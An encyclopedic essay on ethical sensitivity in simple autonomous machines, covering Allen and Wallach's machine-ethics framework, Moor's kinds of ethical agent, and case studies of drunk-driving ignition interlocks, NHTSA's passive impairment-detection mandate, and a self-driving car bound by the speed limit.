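# Ethical Sensitivity in Simple Autonomous Machines

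## What ethical sensitivity means and why it was proposed as a near-term goal

Ethical sensitivity in a machine is the capacity to detect morally relevant features of a situation and to let them affect what the machine does. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study, spanning philosophy and computer science, of how computers and robots could take moral considerations into account when choosing actions. Its best-known form comes from Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, and Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. Oxford University Press published their book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* in 2009, and Allen argued for the idea to a general audience in the New York Times on December 25, 2011.

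Allen and Wallach argued that ordinary machines working unsupervised make decisions that harm people, with no means of taking the harm into account, and that engineers could improve on this well before anyone builds a machine with a human-like mind. This claim is modest compared with much writing about robots and morality, since they did not argue that machines would soon be conscious or accountable for their actions. To take harm into account, a machine would have to detect ethically relevant features, which are facts that bear on how one ought to act, such as a person standing in the road or a passenger having a heart attack. A machine can respond to such facts without any concept of morality. This raises the question of whether such responses are worth having, and in which jobs.

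### Two scales for machines

Wallach and Allen place technology on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. They use autonomy in the engineering sense of operating and choosing among options without direct human control, which doesn't imply free will. A profile of Wallach in Yale Scientific describes ethical sensitivity as a matter of which inputs the technology can use to reach a decision. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace or a fan.

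The thermostat is an odd example because temperature is not a moral matter in itself. It becomes one when the person in the room is frail or newborn, but an ordinary thermostat does not detect frailty. It measures only temperature, which its makers know correlates with comfort and health, so any ethical sensitivity it has is by proxy. Many simple machines work this way, and they fail when the proxy stops correlating with what matters.

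By the same reasoning, a self-driving car is highly autonomous, because it repeatedly sets its own speed, lane and following distance for a whole journey. It is more ethically sensitive than the thermostat, but much less so than its autonomy would suggest. Its sensors detect pedestrians and cyclists and its software keeps the car away from them, so morally important facts do change its behaviour. But engineers chose which facts the car would look for, and these may not include a passenger slumped across the back seat. Driverless trains show the imbalance more clearly. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) called the trains of that time "ethically oblivious" and asked whether a train's software should take account of who is on the track, such as five workers on one branch and a child on the other. A program that advises a hospital on hard cases could have the opposite imbalance.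 It might draw on many moral considerations but have no autonomy, because it can only print advice.

A hammer does not need ethical sensitivity because the person holding it can see what it is about to hit. Lacking that sensitivity becomes a defect as machines grow more autonomous and people no longer supervise them.

### Three levels of machine morality

Wallach and Allen mark three levels on these two scales, though Allen declined to treat them as hard and fast distinctions in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview. At the level of operational morality, designers foresee the situations the machine will meet and fix acceptable behaviour in advance. Functional morality is a built-in capacity to detect ethically relevant features and choose among options accordingly. Full moral agency is the reflective, responsible agency we attribute to normal adult humans. The term "artificial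 moral agent" covers any machine designed to take moral considerations into account when choosing actions, and it does not imply that the machine is responsible for those actions.

In the interview, Allen uses the difference between closed and open environments to explain why a machine might need to detect ethically relevant features even if its designers are conscientious. In a closed environment, the machine meets few kinds of situation and has few options in each. Its designers can decide the morally preferred action for each situation and program it in, so all the moral thinking happens before the machine is switched on. In an open environment, designers cannot list every situation, and the machine has more options in each. Some of the moral thinking then has to happen on the spot, with no human there to do it. The machine must therefore identify the ethically relevant features itself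 and use them to choose among its options, or else act without regard to them.

A second reason designers cannot foresee everything a machine will do is the complexity of the machine itself. Allen and colleagues observed that hundreds of engineers, in different companies and teams, contribute parts to a complex system, so no single person may grasp how the whole will respond to new inputs. Wallach (2010) also relied on this point. It supports a weaker conclusion than the open environment does. A machine that meets situations its designers did not list clearly needs some way to tell which of them matter. If the machine is unpredictable because of its complexity, it may need that ability too, but moral software would add another part that could fail, and simplifying the machine might help more.

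Operational and functional morality are easy to confuse in machines that contain a detector. A lift door that reopens when it touches an arm has detected something morally important, but its designers foresaw the arm and chose the response, so the door's morality is operational. Functional morality begins when a machine has to select a response that nobody paired with the detected feature beforehand. Most of the interesting machines fall somewhere in between, with a detector supplied by their designers and some latitude in how they respond.

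### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, classified ethical agents differently, dividing them into four kinds (Moor, 2006). He explained these kinds again for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Kind of agent | What it takes | Moor's examples | Nearest level in Wallach and Allen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, whether anyone intended them or not | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time; robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of child riders | None |
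| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has ethical considerations built in, typically for safety or security | Collision warnings in aircraft; cash machines that check the balance and limit withdrawals | Operational morality |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and finds reasonable resolutions when principles conflict | The fictional robots of Isaac Asimov | Functional morality, roughly |
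| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | Normal adult humans | Full moral agency |

The match in the table is only rough because Moor's definition of an explicit agent is more demanding than Wallach and Allen's definition of functional morality. For Moor, an explicit agent has general principles or rules of conduct and interprets them to fit the case, and one can think of it as acting from ethics as well as in accordance with ethics. Suppose a robot has learned from examples to back away when the person it is helping looks distressed. It meets Wallach and Allen's description because it detects a relevant feature and selects an option accordingly. But it holds no principle about distress, so it is hard to see how Moor could count it as explicit. Much of what engineers can build in the near term is like that robot.

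Moor's ethical-impact agents have no counterpart among the three levels because the category concerns only effects, and a machine with no ethical sensitivity can still do a great deal of good or harm. The labels have also been used inconsistently. In a talk from about 2018, which the Carnegie Council published, Wallach gave the camel jockeys as Moor's standard example of an implicit agent, though Moor had classed them as ethical-impact agents. Moor also defines his highest category by metaphysical features, while Allen left open whether there is any limit to what machines can do.

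Moor and Allen both wanted engineers to work on the middle ground between implicit and full ethical agents. Moor thought full agents were too ambitious a goal for now and implicit agents too modest. Allen set a lower minimum for what counts as the middle ground.

### The term in psychology

Psychologists used the term "ethical sensitivity" for people long before anyone applied it to robots. In the 1980s, the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components: noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, judging which course of action is right, wanting to follow that course more than the alternatives, and carrying it out. Noticing comes first because someone who sees no moral issue has nothing to judge.

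Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, tried to observe this first step among people who will build robots. They gave 21 doctoral students at the University of Genoa an interactive story about a drone expert who joins the rescue work after an earthquake. At up to four points the students read a short vignette and wrote down whether they saw an ethical concern, and if so what it was. Twenty of the 21 saw one in a plan to try out imperfect drones on real rescue missions. Nine of 13 saw one where the expert offers the incident commander a barely tested landing technique, two of five where the team has left its spare generators behind and thinks of borrowing one, and 19 of 21 where the drones may film casualties. (The numbers of readers differ because each student's choices changed the path of the story.)

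The sample is too small for the percentages to mean much, but the students' written answers are more useful. All 20 who objected to the premature deployment mentioned risk and safety, but only four noticed that a private sponsor was pressing the university team to deploy. So a person can notice that something is wrong and still overlook one of the features that make it wrong. Another student answered that the water landing raised no ethical problem, but insisted in the same reply that the engineer must be honest with the commander about the chance of failure. It is unclear whether that student failed to notice an issue or noticed it and judged it settled. If researchers cannot always separate noticing from judging in a person who explains her answer in writing, they should expect the same difficulty with machines.

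Ethical sensitivity in machines covers more than Rest's first component, because the ethically relevant feature has to affect what the machine does. It therefore includes some judgment and action, but mostly leaves out motivation. Allen remarked that ethical theorists who put the conflict between selfish inclination and duty at the centre of moral agency assume a psychology that artificial agents may not share. But a robot may also lack abilities that people use without effort to notice ethically relevant features, and Allen singled out the ability to detect emotional reactions. He argued that a robot with functional morality should be able to detect the emotional reactions of the people around it and should re-evaluate an action that causes anger or sadness. He meant that the robot should take these reactions into account, not that it must always give way, since the right action sometimes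 makes people angry.

### Three ways to build it

In top-down design, engineers write explicit principles into the machine's control system, such as the Ten Commandments, the utilitarian rule of producing the greatest good, or Asimov's three laws for fictional robots. People can inspect these principles and use them to explain a decision afterwards, but the principles are hard to apply. A utilitarian machine has to predict the consequences of each option. The Yale Scientific profile raises the questions of how far into the future the machine must calculate and how it should measure the value of those consequences. Allen used the term "computational black hole" for cases where applying a rule would require more information than any machine could gather and process.

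Rules also don't enable a machine to detect when they apply. A prohibition on harm has no effect until some part of the machine has classified an event as harm. In the same profile, Wallach listed this problem among the main obstacles to the enterprise. He asked how a system determines that it is in a morally significant situation, which information is relevant, and whether it has enough of it.

In bottom-up design, the machine learns its responses from examples, rewards or simulated evolution instead of following written rules, somewhat as a child learns right and wrong from experience. Such systems can generalise to new situations from limited information, which detection in an open environment requires. But Allen pointed out that once they become complex, it is often unclear why a particular outcome occurred. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach judged in 2009 that the learning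 algorithms of the day fell short of the learning seen in very young children. That judgment should carry little weight now, because it predates the deep-learning systems that transformed machine perception in the following decade.

Wallach and Allen favoured a hybrid of bottom-up training and top-down principles. Allen said that training produces a layer of quick and fundamentally sound reactions, while principles serve to evaluate the results, often after the event, and to retrain the reactions that turned out badly. His example was the rule "Never borrow a tool without asking", which is rigid if the machine applies it whenever its stated condition holds, whatever else is true. People want something closer to a defeasible rule, one that normally holds but gives way when certain other considerations are present. Recognising those considerations takes a sensitivity to context that Allen expected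 to come from training. He said that a machine that learns of a harm it caused and reforms its own principles is perhaps where the project really does slide into science fiction.

The philosopher Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought that Wallach and Allen had given up on explicit rules too soon. They had tested the grand ethical theories, found them unworkable for real-time decisions, and generalised from that to explicit rules as a whole. Danielson pointed to two engineers, Pereira and Saptawijaya, who took a narrower principle, the doctrine of double effect, from studies of people's moral judgements and implemented it in a logic program whose reasons a human can read. The doctrine holds, roughly, that causing harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible when causing the same harm as a means is not. Danielson argued that a special-purpose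 robot may need only a special-purpose morality. This criticism is fair, and it is encouraging for work on simple machines, because a machine with one job faces fewer relevant features than a general moral agent does.

### The argument of December 2011

Allen's newspaper essay, *The Future of Moral Machines*, applied these ideas to a practical recommendation. He began by saying he was sceptical of the "technological singularity", the supposed threshold at which machines of superhuman intelligence suddenly appear, but argued that machine morality deserved hard thought anyway. His everyday examples included an ignition lock that stops a drinking driver even when a sick child needs a doctor. The steps of his argument are as follows.

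1. Machines already select among options that have moral consequences, with little human oversight and in increasingly open environments. (Empirical.)
2. In open environments, designers cannot foresee every situation that calls for a different response. (Empirical, though partly true by the meaning of "open".)
3. Full moral agency in machines is a remote prospect. (Empirical: a forecast.)
4. Engineers can build partial ethical sensitivity with present or imminent technology. (Empirical: a forecast.)
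5. A machine with partial sensitivity is better than an ethically blind one in the same job. (Mixed: what counts as better is a value judgement, and whether the machine achieves it is a matter of observation.)
6. Therefore engineers should work on partial sensitivity now and not wait for full moral agency. (A recommendation.)

There was plenty of evidence that machines already act unsupervised. In his interview Allen had cited software that approves credit-card transactions and allocates hospital resources, and automatic sentries on national borders. The book added the American power blackout of 2003, in which control systems at power plants began shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. Danielson objected that these examples treat different kinds of necessity as the same. A power grid leaves no time for human judgement, whereas a company that mines personal data has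 enough time and only wants to save on wages. He also listed ways of making autonomous machines safe without giving them any morality. Factories fence their robots off, and surgeons keep theirs under close control throughout. A lift is in effect a driverless train, but its shaft keeps people out of its path, so the question of whom to run over doesn't arise.

So the argument depends on autonomous machines continuing to spread into places where nobody can fence them off or supervise them. In the online discussion of the essay, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh pointed out that functional morality becomes necessary only if people delegate more to machines, and that they could decide not to. Allen replied that nobody insists on a human supervisor even for existing systems, whose morality is rudimentary at best, and that the market might drive out costlier supervised ones. He wrote that it is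 fairly clear who could take charge of a self-driving car with a passenger, but not of a driverless delivery vehicle. *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on the *Moral Machines* blog, reproduces a passage from the essay that makes the same prediction. Allen thought prohibition might work for armed robots but would not keep autonomous machines out of homes, the care of the elderly and public spaces.

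Allen said little about full moral agency. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of moral machines* (2011) quotes him as leaving it, for now, "in the domain of science fiction". He said more about how far a machine might get without it, and compared the problem to the board game Go. The best programs of 2011 played like strong amateurs. Allen thought it an open question whether existing methods could match the subtle judgement of the best humans, but a program could be useful long before then. Five years later a program beat one of the world's best players, which supports his claim that machines can approximate subtle judgement and suggests he was too cautious about how soon. Go is a poor guide to ethics, however, because a game ends with a score that both players accept. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubted, for other reasons, that the task should be described as following moral principles.

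The comparison with ethical blindness is open to some doubt, though it looks like the most secure step in the argument. In 2006 Allen and colleagues described how Allen drove from Texas to California and first tried to use a credit card near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer registered a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of spending in between, and flagged the account as suspicious, so he could not buy fuel. An employee removed the flag after he telephoned and explained. The computer was checking for theft, which is clearly a morally relevant feature, and it raised a false alarm by reporting theft where there was none. A blind system would have let him buy the fuel, but it would also have let a thief buy it, which would have been a miss, a failure to detect a feature that is present.

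A machine with partial ethical sensitivity misses fewer ethically relevant facts than a machine with none, but it also raises false alarms. Whether it is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does in the job at hand, and on whether a person can override the machine's default behaviour, as the employee on the telephone could. Allen himself raised a further risk of partial sensitivity when discussing Kismet, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that displays facial expressions. If a robot looks sad when a person looks sad, the person may think it has more empathy than it does and rely on it for help it cannot give.

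The argument still stands, but the comparison has to be checked for each machine. Allen seems to have wanted no more than that. He told Dancy that only a detailed case about the risks would convince him that engineers should not even attempt the more limited goal.

Allen also forecast that the technology for partial sensitivity either existed in 2011 or would exist within five to ten years. In the closing remarks of the online discussion, he was confident that the same period would bring no full moral agents and no machine that anyone need hesitate to switch off. He thought a restricted "functional moral agency", consisting of some capacities for moral evaluation, was possible, and he considered that experiment already under way.

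In a talk in about 2018, well into that period, Wallach said "not very much" had happened in the development of artificial moral agents since the book. He said philosophers had outlined the issues and a few computer scientists had tried first projects, only some of which had substantial funding. He added that deep learning had changed the situation in the preceding few years, though he thought people had oversold it.

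The forecast is hard to score because Allen never specified how much moral evaluation would be enough. The lift door had already met a generous standard before he wrote, while a strict one would require a machine that copes with the unforeseen. Allen concedes in the essay that success in building artificial moral agents "will be hard to gauge". Moor had already proposed comparing a machine's decisions with those of competent people, or asking it to justify them. He would do this one area at a time, because a robot may do well in some situations and badly in others, and this approach suits simple machines well. He then added a separate test that a machine cannot pass through competence alone. Even if a robot were perfectly able to decide what someone should have for her next meal, she would still have the right to choose it herself.

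## An ignition lock that cannot recognise an emergency

Allen's example of an ethically blind machine is a breathalyser wired between a car's key and its ignition. The driver blows into it, and the engine starts only if the alcohol reading is below a set level. Allen compared two drivers who would fail this test. One just wants to get home, while the other had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back seat who needs urgent medical care. The lock stops both drivers because it measures only alcohol.

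The lock has operational morality, and what it detects matters, since drunk drivers kill thousands of people every year. But it has no input for the child's condition, and its rule is rigid, so the engine would stay off even if a sensor reported that the child was ill.

### What Allen's car would detect

Allen proposed instead a car that would track where it has been. Using only a satellite-navigation receiver and an internet connection, it could detect that it had been parked outside a bar for some time, and would then prompt the driver to prove she is sober before the engine starts. It would next estimate the chance of an accident from live traffic information and actuarial tables, which insurers use to predict how often drivers of a given kind crash. The driver could still override the lock by hand. A recorder like an aircraft's black box would keep a log of the override for a time, so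 that after an accident there would be evidence that a person had taken responsibility for the drive.

None of these steps detects the sick child. Time outside a bar is a proxy for drinking, with the same weakness as the thermostat's proxy for comfort. It wrongly flags a barman who has just finished his shift and misses someone who drank at home. Actuarial tables describe classes of drivers and contain nothing about who is in the back seat. The child affects what the car does only if a parent who can see her uses the override. Allen's car would therefore be no better than the breathalyser at recognising an emergency, but it would let a person who recognises one act on it.

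| Part of the design | What the car detects or calculates | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | How long the car has stood outside a bar | How long justifies a test (the designer, beforehand) |
| Sobriety test | Whether the driver is drunk | How much alcohol is too much (the legislature or the designer, beforehand) |
| Risk estimate | The chance of an accident in current traffic | How much risk an emergency justifies (Allen leaves this open) |
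| Override | That somebody used it | Whether this is an emergency (the driver, on the spot) |
| Log | Nothing further; it stores the record | Whether the driver was right (a court, after an accident) |

Allen conceded that the risk estimate "only defers the ethical question" of how to weigh the harm that each option might do. The estimate gives only the probability of one of those harms. To weigh the other, the car would need to know how quickly the child is getting worse and how long an ambulance would take. Even if the car could calculate exactly when an exception would do more good than harm, somebody would have to decide how much danger a parent may impose on strangers for the sake of her own child. There may also be a better option than the two Allen considered. A sober neighbour could drive, or the car could call an ambulance.

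### Court-ordered interlocks

American courts already impose a lock much like the one Allen criticised. *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), describes an ignition interlock as a breath tester wired into the car's ignition system. Drivers typically have to use one for at least six months after an arrest or conviction for drunk driving. In most states it stops the car from starting if the driver's blood alcohol concentration is above 0.02 grams per decilitre. The legal limit for other adult drivers is generally 0.08, or 0.05 in Utah. A parent who had a couple of drinks with dinner might therefore fail the test at a level that is legal for most drivers.

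The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, publishes guidelines for testing ignition interlocks. According to its *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), an interlock tests the driver before the engine starts and again at intervals while it runs. The later tests can catch a driver who drinks on the way or who had a sober friend blow into the device at the start. Some jurisdictions require the horn to sound when a driver fails or ignores a later test. An installer in Iowa told the agency that its technicians considered the horn the greatest single deterrent to having someone else take the test. The device also records every breath sample.

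The interlock has to be accurate at its narrow job. NHTSA's guidelines require that it not lock out an alcohol-free driver in any of 20 trials, and that it distinguish alcohol from cigarette smoke and acetone. The agency's 2010 draft would have allowed one wrongful lockout in 20 trials at 0.008 and one wrongful start in 20 at 0.032. Both test points are some distance from the 0.02 threshold, and most sensor errors occur close to the threshold.

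MADD's *Ignition Interlock Laws in the United States* (2022) reports that interlocks stopped more than 3.7 million attempts to start a car at 0.08 or above between 2006 and 2020. One driver can make several of these attempts in a night, so repeat offences are a better measure. MADD summarises findings from California that compare interlocks with licence suspension alone. Among second-time offenders, interlocks were 58 per cent more effective at preventing another drunk-driving incident in the second year of use. Third-time offenders with only a suspended licence were 3.4 times more likely than those with interlocks to have a fourth conviction or incident.

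MADD campaigns for interlock laws, and comparisons like these can mislead if the drivers who get interlocks were already more careful than the rest. But NHTSA also considers the devices proven to work among convicted drivers. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Where Do States Stand on Ignition Interlock Devices?* (2021) adds that this depends on states following certain best practices, and notes persistent concerns about enforcement. At the time, thirty states required interlocks for all drunk-driving offenders, including first-time ones.

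In the California findings, offenders with interlocks also had a higher crash risk than offenders with suspended licences. MADD attributes this to their being able to drive to work and the shops like anyone else. An interlock checks for alcohol and does nothing about the ordinary dangers of driving. Even so, interlocks appear to prevent a good deal of drunk driving, although they cannot assess a driver's reasons for driving. This suggests that an "ethically blind" device can still be useful.

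### Passive detection in every new car

Congress has asked for a lock that would apply to everyone. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021, directed NHTSA to issue a safety standard by November 15, 2024, requiring new passenger cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. A car could monitor how the person drives, measure whether blood alcohol is at or above 0.08, or do both. The detection has to be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it needs no direct action by the people in the car. That rules out a breathalyser tube and presumably also Allen's car, which prompts the driver to prove her sobriety.

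NHTSA missed the deadline. Its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), said the agency remained committed to a standard but gave no date. The agency had still not formally proposed a rule by October 2026, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an article critical of the mandate. The law has survived so far. Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, that would have cut off money for the rule. A separate repeal bill remained in committee, according to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*.

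Supporters and the regulator disagree about whether the technology is ready. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) claims that it "already exists today" and would not disturb sober drivers. NHTSA's two 2024 technology reviews found no commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Part of the disagreement may be over what "exists" means. A research programme run by NHTSA and the car industry has developed breath and touch sensors, and several states are testing a version in their own vehicles, but the driver has to blow towards it. No car in production can passively detect whether a driver has reached a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08.

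Many cars have cameras that monitor the driver's eyes, mostly to catch drowsiness and inattention. NHTSA warned in a public consultation, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), that drowsy and drunk drivers can look alike to such a system. They may need different responses, because a warning might persuade a tired driver to take a break, while a drunk one might ignore it or drive more recklessly. A system that detects impairment but not its cause therefore has a poor basis for choosing what to do.

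The main obstacle is the error rate, which NHTSA told Congress would be "unacceptably high" for readings around the legal limit. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency said that even a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would actually produce about 227 million, and the agency does not explain its lower figure. One possible reason is that most drivers have no alcohol in their blood, and a decent sensor should rarely read zero as 0.08.

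Drunk driving is also rare as a share of all trips, which makes false alarms more of a problem. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. If a detector gave the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time for drunk and sober drivers alike, it would block about 127 million drunk trips and about 227 million sober ones a year, so nearly two in three of the drivers it stopped would be sober. This calculation is rough, because the estimates of drunk trips and total trips cover different years and the true error rate would vary with the driver's alcohol level. It still shows why a device that works for convicted drivers may be a poor fit for everyone. Courts impose interlocks on a group in which drunk driving is much more common, and they treat some inconvenience as part of the penalty.

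In its 2024 consultation, NHTSA considered several ways to reduce false alarms. The first cars might act only at 0.15 or above, where sensors could be more accurate. Alternatively, a sensor could react to a trace of alcohol, possibly just from hand sanitiser, and the car would act only if a camera or the person's driving then confirmed impairment. NHTSA also suggested using the time of day, because most deaths from alcohol-impaired driving occur between 6 p.m. and 3 a.m.

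These are the kind of contextual cues Allen had in mind, and they might well improve accuracy on average, but they could reduce it in an emergency. The consultation lists uneven speed and repeated hard braking among the possible signs of impairment. A sober parent rushing a sick child to hospital at midnight may show both, and the late hour also counts against her. Unless the car can also detect the emergency, making it more sensitive to drunkenness could make it more likely to stop someone who has a good reason to hurry.

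NHTSA itself asked what would happen to a drunk person stranded alone late at night, exposed to crime or bad weather, and to a drunk camper who needs a car to escape a wildfire. Other stranded drivers might walk home in the road. The critics Hoodline describes add the risk of false alarms, which could leave a sober driver stuck in the same emergency. MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023) cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,100 lives a year once all new cars have it. Crashes involving a driver at or above 0.08 killed 12,429 people in 2023, so the estimate seems to assume a detector that misses few drunk drivers. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm to people whose cars won't move. That harm is probably much smaller, but some of it would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

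### Whether an override defeats the lock

Interlock makers disagreed about overrides when NHTSA revised its guidelines. The agency had proposed that an override, if a device had one, should start the car only once in the whole period of installation, and that the device should record its use and signal the need for service. Consumer Safety Technology opposed overrides, saying they would give a drunk driver "one free pass to drive drunk". Alcohol Countermeasure Systems and LifeSafer supported them. Alcohol Countermeasure Systems replied that some jurisdictions already permitted emergency overrides, typically one per monitoring period. NHTSA's account of the exchange does not identify these jurisdictions or include figures on how often drivers abuse overrides. The agency left the decision to states and local jurisdictions.

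Emergency bypasses do exist for convicted drivers, and the limit on their use matters a great deal. *Model Ignition Interlock Program Legislation*, a draft law from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), calls for a check of the device at least every 60 days. One override per check would come to about six a year, which is a lot for someone with a drink problem. The draft also makes it a violation to bypass an interlock without authorisation from a court or the licensing agency. Officials would therefore decide which bypasses to permit, whereas Allen would leave that to the driver.

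The usual reply to the objection is that logging deters abuse, but it doesn't always. LifeSafer's blog post *There’s No Such Thing As A Disabled Ignition Interlock* explains that the device records every test and the total distance driven, so the next download will show if a truck has covered many miles without a test. If the owner skips the appointment, the police hear about that instead. The man the post describes had hot-wired his interlock even though the record would have exposed him, and the police stopped him because of a fault with his lights.

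A log can deter only if somebody is likely to read it. Interlock programmes download their logs at regular appointments, whether or not anything has gone wrong, but Allen's log is temporary and matters only after an accident. A drunk driver who uses the override and gets home safely would face no penalty, and most people who set out drunk presumably expect to get home safely. Allen's log would therefore deter much less than an interlock's. Regular inspection of every driver's log would solve this, but it would put people with no conviction under the kind of supervision that courts impose on offenders, and critics of section 24220 already fear surveillance.

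Other measures could make an override less tempting. NHTSA asked whether the car should limit its speed while the override is in use. That would make the trip home from the bar slower and more conspicuous, but it would also delay the parent with the sick child. The override could instead call an emergency dispatcher, who could hear about the child and perhaps send an ambulance. A person would then judge the emergency before the drive, much as the card company's employee did when Allen phoned about his blocked account.

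Allen offered the log mainly as evidence of responsibility, and it is better suited to that purpose. It can show that somebody used the override before the crash, but not that there was a sick child or that the same person drove the car. It is also awkward to ask a driver to take responsibility just when a breath test has given reason to doubt her judgement. NHTSA lists some loss of judgement among the typical effects of alcohol at 0.02, the level at which most interlocks lock. A drunk driver can still be responsible for what she does, but her decision to override is weak evidence that the emergency was real.

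The log also leaves open how much responsibility stays with the lock's designers. In the online discussion of Allen's essay, an engineer who had headed a department for over thirty years predicted that corporate lawyers would make all these decisions with liability in mind. A logged override would suit them because it shifts blame from the manufacturer to the driver. Allen agreed that the courts would settle liability first. He also quoted a passage from *Moral Machines* arguing that handing a decision to a machine doesn't excuse the people behind it. *Moral Machines* gives the example of someone who hires a contract killer and cannot plead that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. By the same reasoning, a driver's recorded consent would not excuse a carmaker that had set the threshold carelessly or made the override too easy to use.

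A lock with no override can also be abused, because owners may disconnect it. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops to knowingly disable required safety equipment, but according to NHTSA's consultation, it does not forbid owners to do so. The consultation quotes a federal appeals court that doubted a safety system could be practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". A convicted driver who disconnects an interlock risks a penalty from the court, but an ordinary owner who disconnects a passive lock for fear of being stranded might break no federal rule. The car would then neither stop him from driving drunk nor record that he had driven.

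## A car that never exceeds the speed limit

Imagine a passenger in a self-driving car has a heart attack ten kilometres from a hospital. The car's engineers programmed it never to exceed the posted speed limit, so it continues at the limit, and it would do the same if a wildfire were closing in behind it. Its rule is as rigid as the ignition lock's but less harsh, because the car still makes the journey. The passenger loses a few minutes, and we can roughly estimate how much those minutes would help the passenger and how much risk speeding would pose to other people.

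Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, used a version of the example in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, a 2013 essay for The Atlantic. He wrote only that drivers might legitimately want to exceed the limit "in an emergency", and asked whether a robot car should never break the law. *The Robots May Become More Ethical Than Most of Us*, a 2015 Wall Street Journal essay, gave a different reason for speeding, which is that keeping to a 55 mph limit may be dangerous if the traffic averages 75. The hospital trip comes from Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, who thought most people would favour speeding to a hospital in an emergency (*Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, 2016).

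Lin considered a programmer's bad choice less excusable than a driver's. People forgive a driver who has only a split second to decide, but a programmer has time to get it right. In a later book chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, he wrote that some driving decisions take more than applying traffic law mechanically and seem to require a sense of ethics. A car may need much less than a sense of ethics to detect that a passenger is dying.

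### How a speed rule can fail

The speed limit lacks an exception for the car with the dying passenger. Lawmakers set speed limits to protect people from crashes, and speeding to hospital puts other people in slightly more danger for the sake of something that matters more. Lawmakers commonly exempt ambulances for the same reason, and they could have exempted other vehicles that carry dying people.

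In other cases, obeying the rule defeats its purpose. If the brakes of a lorry behind the car have failed, the car may need to exceed the limit for a few seconds to avoid the kind of crash the limit is meant to prevent. Lin's best example involves the rule against crossing a double yellow line. A small branch sticks out into the road and no traffic is coming the other way. A human driver would cross the line to go round it, but a strictly law-abiding car might stop dead and be hit from behind. Lin also imagined a car that would not drive itself at midday because a headlight was broken.

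Rules can also conflict. Goodall describes a drunk man who falls in front of a driverless car in 2034. The car has no time to brake, but it could cross the double yellow line and hit an empty driverless car instead. It must break either the rule against crossing the line or the rule against hitting people, and adding exceptions helps only if somebody has decided which rule takes priority. Virginia law lets drivers cross the line in some circumstances, "provided such movement can be made safely". Goodall points out that the developer must still decide how sure the car has to be that the way is clear, whether 98 per cent or 99.99 per cent. The right threshold may be lower when the car is avoiding a person than when it is avoiding a plastic bag.

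In the online discussion of his 2011 essay, Allen called rules of thumb "defeasible principles" and said that no general higher-level principle can settle the conflicts between them. If he was right, any complete ranking of rules that engineers write in advance will give the wrong answer in some cases. This is a serious problem for a general moral agent but matters less for a car, because putting people before road markings would settle many of the conflicts a car faces.

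### Four ways to build the car

Engineers could respond to these failures in several ways, which differ in what the car must detect and who decides whether to make an exception.

| Design | What the car has to detect | Who decides about the exception | What happens to the dying passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | Its own speed and the limit | The designers, who allow none | The car stays at the limit |
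| Listed exceptions | Each condition on the list | Designers or lawmakers, beforehand | The car speeds up if medical emergencies are on the list and it detects this one |
| Human override | That somebody used it | A person in the car, on the spot | The car speeds up if somebody is well enough to ask |
| Detection with weighing | The emergency, its urgency and the risk of a crash | The car, using values that designers chose | The car speeds up if the estimated benefit exceeds the estimated harm |

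A rigid rule is easy to test, and other road users can predict what the car will do. Listing exceptions keeps most of that predictability and is still operational morality. But the car must be able to detect when an exception applies. A cabin camera can see that a passenger has slumped over, but people also slump when they fall asleep. Sensors that measure pulse or breathing could distinguish many emergencies from sleep, but they probably couldn't distinguish someone having a stroke from someone who is confused or drunk.

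With an override, the car doesn't have to detect an emergency if a conscious person inside can recognise it. But an override doesn't help a passenger who collapses alone, and people who are merely late could misuse it. As with the ignition lock, an emergency dispatcher could make the decision instead. Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to include a phone link that could be used for this, called eCall, which calls the emergency services after a serious crash or when somebody presses a button.

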